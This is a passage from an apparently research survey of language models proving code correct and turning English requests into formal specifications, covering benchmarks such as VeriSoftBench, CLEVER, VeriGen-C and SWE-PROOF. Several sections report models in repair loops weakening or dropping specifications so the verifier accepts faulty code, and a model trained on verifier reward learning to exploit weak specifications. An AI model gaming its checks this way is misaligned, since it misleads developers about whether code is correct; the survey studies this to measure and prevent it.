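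A better test used 72 lemmas from three Rocq files that nobody had yet translated into the unfinished Lean version of Iris. Opus 4.7 proved them all in under two hours, and none needed more than one retry. The model may have known the mathematics from the Rocq files, but it could not have copied the Lean proofs because none existed.

*RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that memorization is not the main explanation. Its agent for Rocq proved 90.3% of a sample of theorems from public projects, and more than 90% of those tried from a repository published after the language model was released.

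### Who has to find the lemmas

The choice of model does not explain why Aria did so much better than the agents on Vero. Aria used Claude Opus 4.7 and proved everything in Iris, while the newer Opus 4.8 completed only 10 of Vero's 43 repositories in proof-only mode.

Part of the explanation is time. Aria spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each lemma and almost five hours on the slowest. At that average, 63 proofs would take more than five and a half hours, but an agent on Vero has 90 minutes. According to Ye and colleagues, Opus 4.8 never attempted any of the specifications it left unproved in proof-only mode, so it would probably have done better with more time. GPT-5.5 had less to gain, because it completed 25 of its 27 repositories in the first 45 minutes and only two more in the second half.

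The other part is that Aria's lemmas already existed, while the agents on Vero had to invent most of theirs. On a subset of 100 theorems from VeriSoftBench, Gemini 3 Pro proved 65 when it could see the statements of the earlier lemmas in the same file, and 41 when it couldn't. It never saw the lemmas' proofs, so the 24 additional theorems came from knowing which lemmas to use.

The Lean version of Iris suggests something similar. It splits the material in the three translated files into 72 lemmas, while the Rocq version uses 49. On the first attempt, Opus 4.7 proved 90.3% of the Lean lemmas and 75.5% of the Rocq lemmas. Kan and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the smaller steps, although the change of proof assistant may also have helped.

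This would also explain the low scores on the full VeriSoftBench, where the model does not see the earlier lemmas from the same file. Xin and colleagues gave each general model eight attempts with three rounds of repair. In the easier version, the model also received exactly the definitions and lemmas from other files that the human proof had used. Gemini 3 Pro proved 41.0% of the 500 theorems with this help and 34.8% when it had to find them among everything else in the repository, so finding the right material was a fairly small part of the problem.

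Goedel-Prover-V2, a specialised prover that does well on mathematical theorems, proved only 5.6% of the theorems in the easier version. Xin and colleagues did not separate the possible reasons, which include the unfamiliar definitions and the small number of attempts. Theorems that depended on long chains of definitions and lemmas were also harder to prove. Gemini 3 Pro's success rate fell from 38.0% for chains of one to three steps to 21.1% for chains of seven or more. Both rates are below its overall 41.0%, which is possible only if its success rate was much higher on theorems without a chain, so the exact numbers need some caution. Chain length predicted failure better than the length of the human proof did.

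About half of the failures occurred because the model used a name that did not exist in the project. An agent that can search the files and run Lean should make this mistake much less often, and later agents did far better. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT*, the comparison of agent programs described earlier, reports runs in which Claude Opus 5 proved all 100 theorems in the subset, even at low effort. The best score Xin and colleagues had reported on that subset was 69, by Aristotle. But the paper gives scores only for this subset, so it does not show how Opus 5 would do on the harder theorems among the 500.

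Results on seL4, an operating-system kernel, fit the same pattern. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. Its original proof took about 20 person-years, and its proofs have since grown to roughly 200,000 lines of Isabelle. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained AutoReal-Prover, a small model with 7 billion parameters, on seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 seL4 theorems it had not seen. It proved 37.1% of them with five attempts each, and 341 (51.7%) with up to 256.

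AutoReal-Prover also received the definitions and lemmas that the human proofs had used. On a group of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with this material and 24 without it, while the untrained model proved 6 with it and 1 without. The material therefore helped more when the model had already learned how seL4 proofs work.

The 341 successful proofs were mostly very short, with 670 steps in total, or about two each. Among the larger groups of theorems, the model did worst on those that connect the kernel's design to its C code, proving 13 of 46. Zhou and colleagues cite a newer prover that averaged 77% on seL4 theorems, but only about 20% on those with human proofs longer than ten lines. A large human proof effort like seL4 contains many short proofs because people have already broken the long arguments into lemmas.

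If finding the lemmas is the bottleneck, one remedy is to collect useful ones in advance. *VeriBase* (2026) describes a system that has an agent prove programming exercises in Lean, then generalises the recurring lemmas and puts them in a library. It obtained 3,239 reusable theorems from 3,835 proved tasks. A library like this should help with common operations on lists and numbers, but it is unlikely to contain the invariant for the piggy bank, which depends on how that program works. Somebody would still have to find invariants of that kind for each new repository.

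Nobody seems to have published results on Vero for newer models such as Opus 5.5, which proved every theorem in VeriContest. Current models could therefore probably do better than the 27 repositories. The jump from 69 to 100 on the VeriSoftBench subset is a poor guide to how much better, because that test supplied the lemmas from the same file. Vero also doesn't test whether agents can maintain proofs as a repository changes, since each agent's work ends after 90 minutes.

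## How does autoformalization write a specification, and how can the result be checked?

Most of the provers described so far started from a specification that someone else had written. A developer who asks a language model for code usually has only a few sentences of English. Autoformalization has to turn those sentences into a precondition and a postcondition, and if either is wrong, the prover will try to prove the wrong statement.

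### From a request to a formula

The full process has six steps, though many systems skip some of them. For "return the largest element of a non-empty list", it might go like this:

1. Extract the requirements. There are three: the list is not empty, no element exceeds the answer, and the answer is itself an element of the list. The last two are both contained in the word "largest".
2. Resolve any ambiguity. This request has little, but "the second-largest element" of [5,5,3] could be 5 or 3, and somebody has to choose.
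3. Write the requirements as a formal statement in Lean, Dafny or a similar language.
4. Type-check the statement. This catches undefined names and nonsense such as comparing a list with a number.
5. Test whether the statement means what the request meant.
6. Revise the statement, or the request itself, if a test fails.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, built a pipeline of this kind for medical devices, called VeriMed. They tried it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood. One example is "If bolus is active and infused volume exceeds 400 mL, the alarm shall activate", where a bolus is a single dose of fluid. The formal version is

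$$(\text{bolus active} \wedge \text{volume} > 400) \Rightarrow \text{alarm active}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the formulas. Hall and Eiers gave it a fixed list of 85 variables, so that all 64 formulas used the same names and the solver Z3 could reason about them together. Z3 could read the model's first version of the whole set.

That only shows that the formulas were well formed. VeriMed's formulas describe the machine at a single moment, so they can only approximate a requirement that the blood pump "stops and remains stopped". They contain nothing that corresponds to "remains", and no type-checker will detect the omission.

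### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Suppose the model overlooks the requirement that the answer must be in the list. It keeps the precondition $n \ge 1$, but its postcondition is only the first half of the full one:

$$\forall j,\; 0 \le j < n \Rightarrow a[j] \le m$$

The faulty program that starts with m := 0 and i := 0 meets this weak specification. The proof uses the loop invariant "i lies between 0 and n, and none of the first i elements exceeds m". The invariant holds at the start because i is 0 and there are no elements to compare. Each pass preserves it because the program raises m whenever it reaches a larger element. At the end i equals n, so no element of the list exceeds m. The proof is correct, but the program still returns 0 on [-2,-1]. A program that ignored the list and always returned the largest machine integer would also meet the specification.

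Experts make the same mistake. In CLEVER, the set of 161 Lean problems, one task is to find the second-smallest number in a list, but its reference specification did not require the answer to be in the list.

No proof can rule out this kind of error, because a proof connects formal statements and the intention behind a request is not a formal statement. Someone could write the intention down as a second formula and prove that the two formulas agree, but the second might also be wrong. At some point a person has to read a formula or look at examples and decide whether they match what the person wanted. Checks can still find errors and make some kinds of error unlikely.

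The table shows what happens when each of the usual checks runs on the weak specification.

| Check | Result for the weak specification |
|---|---|
| Type-checking | Passes |
| Right answers, such as 3 for [3,1,2] | Passes, because it accepts them |
| Wrong answers that are too small, such as 2 for [3,1,2] | Passes, because it rejects them |
| Wrong answers that are too large, such as 5 for [3,1,2] | Caught, because it accepts them |
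| Answers from mutated programs | Caught only if some mutant returns too large a number |
| Proof of equivalence to the full specification | Caught, because the two disagree about the answer 5 for [3] |
| Satisfiability | Passes |
| Translation back into English | Caught if the translation is accurate and the comparison careful |
| Several independent formalizations | Caught if at least one of them includes the missing clause |
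| Question to the user | Caught if the question shows an answer that is too large |

### Testing with wrong answers

To test a postcondition on examples, a computer must be able to run it. Xie and colleagues wrote Post2Exe, a tool for VeriContest that translates Verus postconditions into ordinary Rust programs. For example, "every element is at most m" becomes a loop that compares each element with m. The tool could translate 85% of the benchmark's postconditions. People reviewed the rest, which include statements about an unlimited range of values.

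The tests also need wrong answers, which Xie and colleagues produced in three ways. They had a language model write five plausible but flawed versions of each program, and kept the versions that passed some but not all of the ordinary tests. They then used a standard tool to make small changes to the correct program. If there were still too few wrong answers, they altered the right answers directly. The median problem had 2,610 of these negative tests.

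The largest-element function shows why it helps to have several sources of wrong answers. The correct program starts with m := a[0]. Replacing > by < makes it return the smallest element, and stopping the loop early makes it miss elements at the end. Any wrong answers these changes produce are too small, and the weak specification rejects those, so the tests would not reveal its fault. Starting from 0 would reveal it, but only on a list of negative numbers. Changing the right answer from 3 to 5 is crude but reveals the fault immediately.

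Using negative tests, Post2Exe exposed 60 incomplete postconditions in VeriContest that had already passed expert review. These tests pair permitted inputs with wrong outputs, so they don't check the preconditions. Xie and colleagues left those to human reviewers because preconditions are usually simple. In VERINA, Ye and colleagues also test the preconditions, but the median task has only 12 negative tests. As with programs, passing every test doesn't prove that a specification is right.

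### Proving equivalence to a reference

A proof of equivalence covers every input. If P is the precondition, W the generated postcondition and F the reference, the claim to prove is

$$\forall x, y,\; P(x) \Rightarrow (W(x,y) \Leftrightarrow F(x,y))$$

This is false for the weak specification, and [3] and 5 are the counterexample. But a developer who asks for new code has no reference to compare with. Even in a benchmark that has one, the result is only as good as the reference.

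The exact form of the claim also matters. CLEVER treats a specification as a statement about a function f and an input x, and calls two specifications P and Q equivalent if exactly the same functions satisfy them on all inputs:

$$\forall f,\; (\forall x,\; P(f,x)) \Leftrightarrow (\forall x,\; Q(f,x))$$

The formula also counts two specifications as equivalent when neither can be satisfied, because both sides are then false for every f. For example, the specifications for the largest and smallest elements are both unsatisfiable without their preconditions, so they count as equivalent. Sosso and colleagues audited CLEVER and found that Claude had proved two equivalences that held only for this reason. They suggest comparing the specifications input by input, or requiring an example program that meets each one.

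### Checks that need no reference

A solver can check a specification without the code it describes. Hall and Eiers used Z3 to check whether their 64 formulas could all be true together, whether each rule's trigger condition could occur, whether each rule could be broken, and whether any rule followed from the others. The formulas did not contradict one another, and every rule could apply within the machine's basic limits, but two rules were redundant.

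One of these requirements specifies what the machine must do when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid goes beyond its permitted limits. Another states that the conductivity "must be within 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm". When both are translated into formulas, the second rules out the emergency that the first is meant to handle. The second was probably intended as a demand on the machine, but the formula treats it as a fact about the world. Hall and Eiers recommend that an engineer review such cases.

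These checks catch specifications that are impossible or empty, but not ones that are wrong in other ways. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each of the 64 requirements by hand. One faulty version reversed a rule that requires a disconnection and an alarm when the dialysis fluid is colder than 33°C. All 64 altered sets were still free of contradictions, so the consistency check caught none of the faults. Comparing each altered formula with the original caught 63 of the 64, but that again requires a trusted original.

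Checking whether a rule can be broken guards against statements that are always true. Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification*, had three language models annotate 355 C programs and found that some annotations were always true. A verifier accepts such annotations easily, but they don't help prove the program correct. The weak specification for the largest element, by contrast, can be broken, since it rejects 2 for [3,1,2].

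*Translation back into English* seems more promising, but its value depends largely on what one compares. Hall and Eiers had the model translate each formula back into English, then formalized that English and compared the two formulas. All 64 requirements in one set passed, as did 135 of 144 requirements for a pump that delivers pain medication. The other nine passed after one repair.

The weak specification would pass this test too. An accurate English translation of it would be "the answer is at least as large as every element", and formalizing that sentence gives the same weak formula again. The test shows that the translation is stable, but it can miss an error in the first formula. Hall and Eiers also scored the similarity of the two English texts, which averaged 96%, but a single missing condition may hardly change this score. They acknowledge that none of their checks directly measures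 whether a formula is faithful.

A better check compares the English translation with the original request, clause by clause. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) does this in a tool called Monty, which turns one English sentence about a Java method into an executable assertion. A model writes five candidates. For each one, a model describes the formula in English, then checks whether every clause of the description matches one in the original sentence, and vice versa. This check produces a score between -1 and 1, and Monty rejects candidates that average less than 0.6 over eight repetitions. For the weak specification, a good judge would detect that "largest element" implies membership in the list and that the description doesn't mention it.

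The judge is often wrong, though. Given one correct and one incorrect candidate, the score ranked the correct one higher only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The four alternatives that Liu and colleagues tried did so 61% or 62% of the time.

*Formalizing a requirement several times independently* can reveal that it has more than one reading. Hall and Eiers had Claude formalize each of 64 requirements five times and used Z3 to look for cases where the versions disagreed. It found such cases for 12 requirements. Two of them set thresholds for detecting air in the blood at flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and a flow of exactly 200 falls in both ranges. For all 12, the model was able to use the solver's examples to rewrite the unclear sentences until the five versions agreed.

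Agreement only means that the model now formalizes the sentence in one way. That interpretation could be wrong, so VeriMed shows the new wording to the user. Five samples from the same model can also share an error. If the model omitted the membership clause nine times in ten, there would be a 59% chance that all five versions left it out and agreed.

### Asking the user

Because few people can judge a page of Lean, Monty tries to find questions that most people can answer, such as whether 0 is the right answer for [-2,-1]. It runs the program on generated tests and divides the candidate specifications into those that hold on every test and those that fail on at least one. It then takes the best-scoring candidate from each group. If both groups have one, it looks for an input on which the two differ and asks the user about it.

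Suppose Monty has the faulty largest-element program, the full specification and the weak one, and both specifications score high enough. The weak specification holds on every test, but the full one fails as soon as the test generator tries a list of negative numbers. Monty would then ask whether 0 is acceptable for a list like [-2,-1], and the answer "no" would select the full specification. With the correct program, both specifications hold on every test, so Monty would ask nothing and choose by score alone. It could then choose the weak specification.

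Liu and colleagues evaluated Monty on 541 assertions from 22 Java classes, and counted an answer as right if it was equivalent to a reference. On the largest set, of 416 assertions, the first candidate from the open model GPT-oss was right for 85.3%, and Monty's final choice for 89.7%. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder, the share rose only from 75.0% to 75.7%. The main benefit for this weaker model was that Monty returned no answer when it would often have been wrong. It left 72 tasks unanswered, and 91.6% of the answers it did return were right.

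The improvement was smaller for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8. On a sample of 96 assertions, 90.6% of its first answers were right, compared with 92.6% of the answers Monty returned.

All the models in the main comparison had trouble formalizing sentences that were deliberately false about the program. GPT-oss with Monty formalized 57.6% of them correctly, and Qwen2.5-Coder 7.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that models tend to write assertions that look valid. This is dangerous in a tool for checking code, because the tool can write a specification that matches the bug.

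Questions contributed very little to these results. With GPT-oss, there were only 15 tasks out of 541 in which Monty asked a question and one of the two candidates was right, and it chose the right one in 13 of them. The "user" was a program that looked up the answer in the reference, so the experiment doesn't show how well real people would answer.

One of CLEVER's problems shows how useful a clarifying question could be. The task is to write a function that finds a root of a polynomial of odd degree and returns it as a fraction. Every specification the agents wrote required an exact root, but $x^3 + 2$ has no root that is a fraction, so no program can satisfy them. The reference specification accepts an approximate root, which the English description doesn't mention. A satisfiability check might reveal that the requirement is impossible to meet, but only the person who wants the root can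 decide how accurate the approximation must be.

### The audit of CLEVER

In each CLEVER problem, the model writes a specification from an English description, proves it equivalent to a reference specification, writes the program, and proves that the program meets the reference specification. The problems come from HumanEval, a popular set of short Python exercises. In the original evaluation, with ten minutes per attempt, no system completed all four steps for more than one of the 161 problems.

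Sosso and colleagues tried again with coding agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi K2.5. All three could run Lean and search its library. An agent that could not prove two specifications equivalent had to report whether it had run out of approaches to try, found an error in one of the specifications, or decided that both were reasonable readings of the description.

Sosso and colleagues combined Claude's reports, inspected them by hand and identified 80 faulty reference specifications, half of the CLEVER benchmark. They sent every finding to the CLEVER team, which reviewed each one, accepted them all and is correcting the benchmark.

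The 80 faulty specifications had all passed the type-checker. In 48 of them, the fault involved a feature of Lean that is easy to misuse. The most common mistake was writing "and" instead of "if ... then". For example, one specification required the input text to be alphabetic, when it should have described what happens if the text is alphabetic. No program can meet that requirement, because a program does not choose its input. In another 12 cases, missing brackets changed the meaning. Other specifications described the wrong task, such as finding the smallest prime instead of the largest.

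Other models support Claude's verdicts. In 77 of the 81 problems where Claude found the reference or one of its helper functions faulty, at least one of GPT-5.4 and Kimi also blamed the reference, though their reports did not count towards the result. All three models may have seen CLEVER in training, but that is unlikely to have made them reject its specifications. In a sample of 16 problems, GPT-5.1, whose training data ends before CLEVER's release, flagged seven of the nine faulty ones and none of the sound ones.

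Proving programs correct was much worse at finding the faults. Claude proved a program against 34 of the 81 faulty specifications, including 13 of the 17 that were too weak but only 21 of the other 64. An earlier study by Feng and colleagues, which Sosso and colleagues cite, tested the specifications on random inputs and flagged only 18 problems.

With so many bad references, the agents' own specifications got very different scores depending on the criterion:

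| Agent's model (Sosso and colleagues) | Specification judged valid | Specification proved equivalent | Program proved, specification valid | Program proved, specification equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 41.6% | 96.2% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.2% | 37.3% | 90.4% | 36.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.0% | 28.6% | 75.2% | 24.2% |

The first two columns cover all 161 problems and count a problem as a success if any of an agent's runs succeeded. Claude had three runs and the other agents had two each. The last two columns leave out four problems that nobody can fairly solve. Two of those depend on open questions in mathematics, including the Collatz conjecture.

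To decide whether a specification was valid, a fresh copy of the same agent compared it with the reference and judged whether it was a reasonable reading of the description. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's judgements and found them reliable, but the CLEVER team confirmed only the faults in the benchmark. Claude's later proof attempts sometimes exposed errors that the comparison had missed. Three specifications from GPT-5.4 and Kimi passed the equivalence test because they repeated the reference's mistake. So 98.8% is probably somewhat too high.

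The 41.6% is certainly too low, since a specification should not match a faulty reference. On the 80 problems with sound references, Claude wrote valid specifications for 78, and 65 of these were equivalent to the reference. The other 13 were for problems whose descriptions allowed more than one reading. In one of them, the reference accepted the right numbers in any order, while the agents required them in input order.

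Sosso and colleagues tried to close this gap and mostly failed. They gave the agents examples and detailed advice on style. With this help, Claude wrote 157 valid specifications instead of 147, but the number equivalent to a reference fell from 59 to 56. They then asked Claude to write a specification for every reasonable reading of the 105 problems it still hadn't matched. Only 15 of the resulting 290 specifications were equivalent to a reference.

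The 96.2% in the table means that Claude proved programs correct for 151 of 157 problems, against specifications that it had written and judged itself. A more independent measure uses the reference specifications for the 78 problems with sound references and no other defects. Claude proved programs correct against the reference for 70 of these problems, and GPT-5.4 did so for 72, or 92.3%. This doesn't measure how well the agents write specifications, because they were given the reference. When the agent also had to write an equivalent specification, as CLEVER's own rules require, the best result was 59 of all 161 problems. That is still far more than the earlier result of one, although the agents had newer models, better tools and more time.

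### Why success rates differ so much

The same specifications from Claude score 41.6% or 98.8% depending on who or what judges them, so a success rate means little unless the criterion is stated. Hall and Eiers report 98.5%, which is the share of 65 safety questions for which the model's final answer followed from the formulas. This doesn't measure formalization, because an answer can follow from a wrong formula.

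Differences in the English text also matter. Liu and colleagues produced most of their sentences by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe existing assertions, so each sentence had a definite formal meaning and usually covered only one property of a method. When one of the researchers wrote 39 sentences by hand for other classes, the share that GPT-oss got right at the first attempt fell from 85.3% to 74.4%. The CLEVER descriptions leave more room for interpretation. They often don't cover unusual inputs, such as negative numbers or unexpected characters, and these inputs accounted for just over half of the disagreements that Sosso and colleagues classified there as differences in interpretation.

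Tools and repeated attempts explain some of the remaining difference between the VeriContest and CLEVER results. GPT-5.5 scored 57% on VeriContest with one attempt per problem, and most of its failures contained syntax errors. The agents on CLEVER could run Lean while they worked, and every specification they wrote in the first run compiled.

None of these studies measured how often people accept a wrong specification of their own request, which is what a developer would most like to know. Hall and Eiers leave the final check to a user but did not test it with users, Liu and colleagues simulated the user, and Sosso and colleagues relied mainly on the agents.

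## Does the loop help when the model writes its own specification?

A model that writes the specification, the code and the proof can use each to correct the others. If the proof fails for the faulty largest-element program, the model can repair the line `m := 0`. A failed proof can also reveal a wrong specification, such as one that is missing a precondition.

But the model could also keep the faulty program and delete the half of the postcondition that it violates. Either edit removes the error, so a loop that stops as soon as the verifier accepts would stop after either one. Tan's small model learned to exploit weak specifications when it was trained with the verifier's verdict as its reward, but a model in a repair loop can do much the same without any training.

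### Repairs that weaken the specification

In *From Natural Language to Verified C*, Wang and Sun (2026) measured how often repairs do this. Their system, VeriGen-C, has GPT-5.4 turn an English request into a C function with a formal specification. Frama-C then generates the verification conditions and sends them to SMT solvers. If Frama-C rejects the file or leaves a condition unproved, the model receives the relevant messages, diagnoses the cause and attempts a repair. For up to five rounds, it may change only the specification and the proof hints. It gets up to three more rounds, in which it may also change the code, only if the failures suggest that the code's structure is blocking the proof.

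Once Frama-C accepts the result, a separate checker compares the specification with the request clause by clause. It rejects specifications that contradict the request or contain nothing specific to the task, such as those that only require valid memory accesses.

Wang and Sun also ran a version without the diagnosis. It produced its first drafts the same way, but after every failure the model could rewrite the code and the specification together. In each table cell, the first number is how many tasks Frama-C verified, and the second is how many of those also passed the checker.

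| Benchmark | One answer, no repair | Repair without diagnosis | Full VeriGen-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X, 164 tasks | 13, 9 | 80, 39 | 95, 73 |
| FM-Bench, 70 tasks | 31, 31 | 58, 9 | 61, 56 |
| LiveCodeBench Lite, 201 tasks | 21, 13 | 128, 54 | 142, 118 |

On FM-Bench, repair without diagnosis nearly doubled the number of verified programs to 58. Only 9 of those had a specification that matched the request, compared with 31 when the model gave a single answer with no loop. Another 46 had specifications with no clause about the task. Repair without diagnosis helped on the other two benchmarks, although more than half of the programs it verified there failed the checker.

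The full system's answers passed both checks on 44.5% of HumanEval-X tasks, compared with 5.5% for single answers. On FM-Bench the full system reached 80.0% and single answers 44.3%, while on LiveCodeBench Lite the two rates were 58.7% and 6.5%. Much of this gain probably came from fixing annotations. On HumanEval-X, 142 of the 164 single answers contained errors that stopped Frama-C before it could attempt a proof.

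It is a little surprising that VeriGen-C preserved the specifications so well, since its first repairs change only the specification. Wang and Sun think that unrestricted repair rewrites too much at once. But they removed the diagnosis together with the limits on what each repair may change, so their experiment doesn't show which of the two protects the specification.

The checker also accepts a specification that covers only one branch or direction of the requested behaviour, so it would probably accept the first half of the postcondition for the largest element. The shares of outputs with a faithful specification are therefore probably well below 44.5%, 80.0% and 58.7%. One expert independently judged all 298 verified outputs and agreed with the checker on 290. In four of the eight disagreements, the checker had accepted a specification that contradicted the request.

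### Accepted with no postcondition

Sometimes there is no specification to weaken. In *VERIFIED BUT VACUOUS*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a pipeline from Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025) in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. Vempaty and colleagues ran it with Claude Opus 4.7, making ten attempts at each of the 164 HumanEval problems. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs (99.1%).

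Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had a postcondition that did not refer to a separately defined specification, and only 1.9% had a postcondition that did. On two other sets of Python problems, the last group made up 2.7% and 2.3% of accepted programs.

The cause is probably the example in the prompt, which shows the model a method without a postcondition, followed by some test cases. Dafny assumes that these test cases hold while it verifies the program, and checks them only when the program runs. It proves other properties, such as that the program terminates and never reads outside a list. Vempaty and colleagues don't regard this as a fault in the pipeline, but they object to using the acceptance rate to describe what the pipeline achieves.

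The 1.9% comes from a quick check that looks for at least one postcondition naming a function or predicate from the specification file. Because the check looks only at names, it would reject the full postcondition for the largest element if the model had written it directly into the program. It would also accept a postcondition that refers to a predicate called `MaxCorrect`, even if that predicate is always true. Failing the check therefore does not prove that the other 98.1% of specifications were empty. The figure for missing postconditions is more reliable, and it means that at most 5.3% of the accepted programs came with a proof about their answers, even if every postcondition the model wrote was a good one.

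Of all attempts, 92.6% passed HumanEval's tests, but only 1,270 passed a larger set of tests for the same problems. Dafny accepted 1,625 programs, so at least 355 of them failed a test in the larger set.

Vempaty and colleagues also build their own pipeline, VCG, so they have an interest in showing that such checks matter. One agent in VCG writes the specification, another writes the code, and a third works on the proof. The check for a tie to the specification runs inside the loop, so every component that VCG reports as verified has passed it.

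VCG was tested on problems that required solutions in Rust. On a Rust version of MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, VCG fully verified 1,080 of 2,080 attempts, but 124 of those 1,080 (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, it fully verified 1,545 of 6,870 attempts, and 229 of those 1,545 (14.82%) failed. These failures could have come from weak specifications or from errors in the translation to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the tests, or in the tests themselves.

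Hidden tests only expose a weak specification if the code is also wrong. Vempaty and colleagues therefore ran VeriContest's own specification checks on the 1,316 verified LeetCode programs that had passed the hidden tests, and only 535 (40.7%) passed. So only about a third of all the fully verified programs had both correct code and a specification that the benchmark accepted. VCG succeeded end to end on 7.79% of all 6,870 attempts. GPT-5.5 had reached 5.51% on the same problems, but the budgets and repair procedures differed, so the comparison isn't fair.

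### What happens if the specification cannot change

In *SELF-SPEC VERIFIABLE CODE GENERATION* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model writes the specification first and cannot change it later, so it cannot weaken it to get the code verified. The verifier's errors go into a repair plan, which the model uses to write several new versions of the code and of hints such as loop invariants. The system keeps the first version that verifies.

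Their benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 100 problems each in C, Java, Rust and Python. Every problem has a hidden, hand-written list of requirements. An output is a joint success if the verifier accepts it and an automatic check finds that the specification covers the whole list. (A specification that covers the list may still demand too much.)

Qian and colleagues also tried a more careful way of writing the specification, in which the model lists the requirements, formalizes them, and reviews the result. The table shows their results averaged over four models and all four languages.

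| Method | Accepted by the verifier | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| One specification, one program | 71.0% | 44.1% |
| Verifier feedback added | 80.3% | 46.8% |
| Careful specification, no feedback | 65.6% | 45.6% |
| Careful specification and feedback | 75.7% | 49.1% |

Verifier feedback raised the acceptance rate by about nine points but joint success by less than three. In an extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 on the C problems, feedback raised the number of verified programs from 34 to 60 but joint successes only from 8 to 11. Repairing the code cannot add a requirement that is missing from the specification. The careful specifications lowered the acceptance rate by five points, while joint success rose slightly.

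When Qian and colleagues supplied a correct specification, the models verified more programs in nearly every comparison than when they wrote their own, with an average difference of 12.4 points when both improvements were on. This suggests that the models' own specifications were not mostly too weak, since a weak specification should be easier to satisfy than a full one. Some were presumably wrong in ways that made a proof difficult or impossible, although the correct specification may also have helped by telling the models more about the task.

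The gains in acceptance can be much larger for models that have trouble writing Dafny at all. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code*, Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) fed Dafny's error messages back to seven open-weight models on 11 sets of competition problems. GPT-OSS 120B went from no successes to 9 out of 11 when it also received the method's signature, and Gemma 4-31B reached 10 out of 11. These are again acceptance rates, and a model can satisfy Dafny with a trivial specification, so they added outside tests.

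### Real issues with formal specifications

A request to fix a bug in a large project is usually vaguer than a programming exercise. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) adds formal specifications and proofs to all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the developers' fix and hidden tests, and an agent resolves the issue if its patch passes the tests. Most of the fixes are small, with a median of four lines added and two removed.

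In one issue, the axis of a Matplotlib histogram does not adjust to fit the whole plot. The formal specification requires the box around the plot to contain every point and each of its four sides to touch a point. These requirements apply the two-part postcondition for the largest element to the largest x and y coordinates, and its reverse to the smallest.

Ma and colleagues built each specification in three systems: Nagini, which verifies annotated Python using an SMT solver, Velvet and ordinary Lean. A language-model agent wrote the drafts, with access to the developers' fix and the hidden tests. Each draft then had to pass a series of gates:

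1. A version of the fixed code must verify against the specification, and a version of the original buggy code must fail. (All 1,709 buggy versions failed.)
2. The verifier must reject at least 80% of the programs made by small random changes to the correct one. It rejected about 99% overall.
3. Where a comparison is possible, the verified code and the repaired Python function must agree on a large set of generated inputs, usually at least 100,000.
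4. Other agents, which have not seen the fix, look for a wrong program that verifies or for correct behaviour that the specification forbids. The verifier or the real code decides whether they have succeeded.
5. Another agent tries to work out the fix from the specification alone. If it can, the specification gives away too much to be a fair test.

A failure at any gate sends the specification back for revision. The verifier checks a version of the code written in its own language, not the final Python patch, so Ma and colleagues acknowledge that verification does not strictly prove that the patch works. They also had to assume some behaviour of functions that the fix calls but does not change.

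They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help. The table gives the share of issues it resolved.

| What the agent had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Only the issue and the repository | 85.0% |
| A verifier, with the agent writing its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

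Passing the hidden tests turned out to be weak evidence that a patch was right. For each baseline patch that passed, an agent looked for a new test that the patch failed and the developers' fix passed. This reduced the success rate from 85.0% to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues describe the difference as about a quarter of the test-passing patches, but the 26.8 points are a share of all 500 issues. As a share of the patches that passed, it is 31.5%. (An appendix states that this audit had not been run, although two tables include it. A similar audit of patches written with English specifications found violations in 29.0%, so the result is at least plausible.)

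A correct formal specification raised the resolution rate from 85.0% to an average of 95.1%. Revealing which functions to change can explain about three of those ten points, since giving the location alone raised the rate to 88.2%. Most of the rest probably came from telling the agent exactly what behaviour the tests would require. In one scikit-learn issue, the public discussion proposes limiting a threshold to 1, but the hidden test requires it to be infinite. No specification could match that test without mentioning infinity. Such unavoidable hints affected only 11 of the 500 Lean specifications, so they cannot explain much of the gain from using Lean. But all the specifications came from agents that had seen the answer.

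The English version of the specification raised the resolution rate even further, to 97.8%, so the gain on hidden tests doesn't seem to depend on formal language or proof. Ma and colleagues argue that the formal version helps in another way. With a formal specification, the success rate fell by only 0.9 points when the code also had to verify and match the Python patch. With an English one, it fell by 17.8 points, to 80.0%, when agents searched for counterexamples. Because these drops come from different checks, the real advantage of the formal specifications may be smaller than they suggest. In the formal settings, three language-model judges compared the verified code with the patch, and nobody ran the counterexample search on those patches.

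### Why the agent's own specifications did not help

Agents that wrote their own formal specifications resolved 84.8% of the issues on average, about the same as agents with no specification. Requiring the code to verify against the specification made hardly any difference, so the proof was not the obstacle.

Agents did much better when they received a correct specification than when they wrote their own. This may be because an agent's own specification contains only what the agent has already understood. If it misreads the issue, it can put the same mistake into the code and the specification, and the proof will succeed. Using the verifier too late is a less likely explanation. With Nagini, only 24% of the runs had a verified program before the agent first edited the repository, but the share was the same when the agents received a correct specification.

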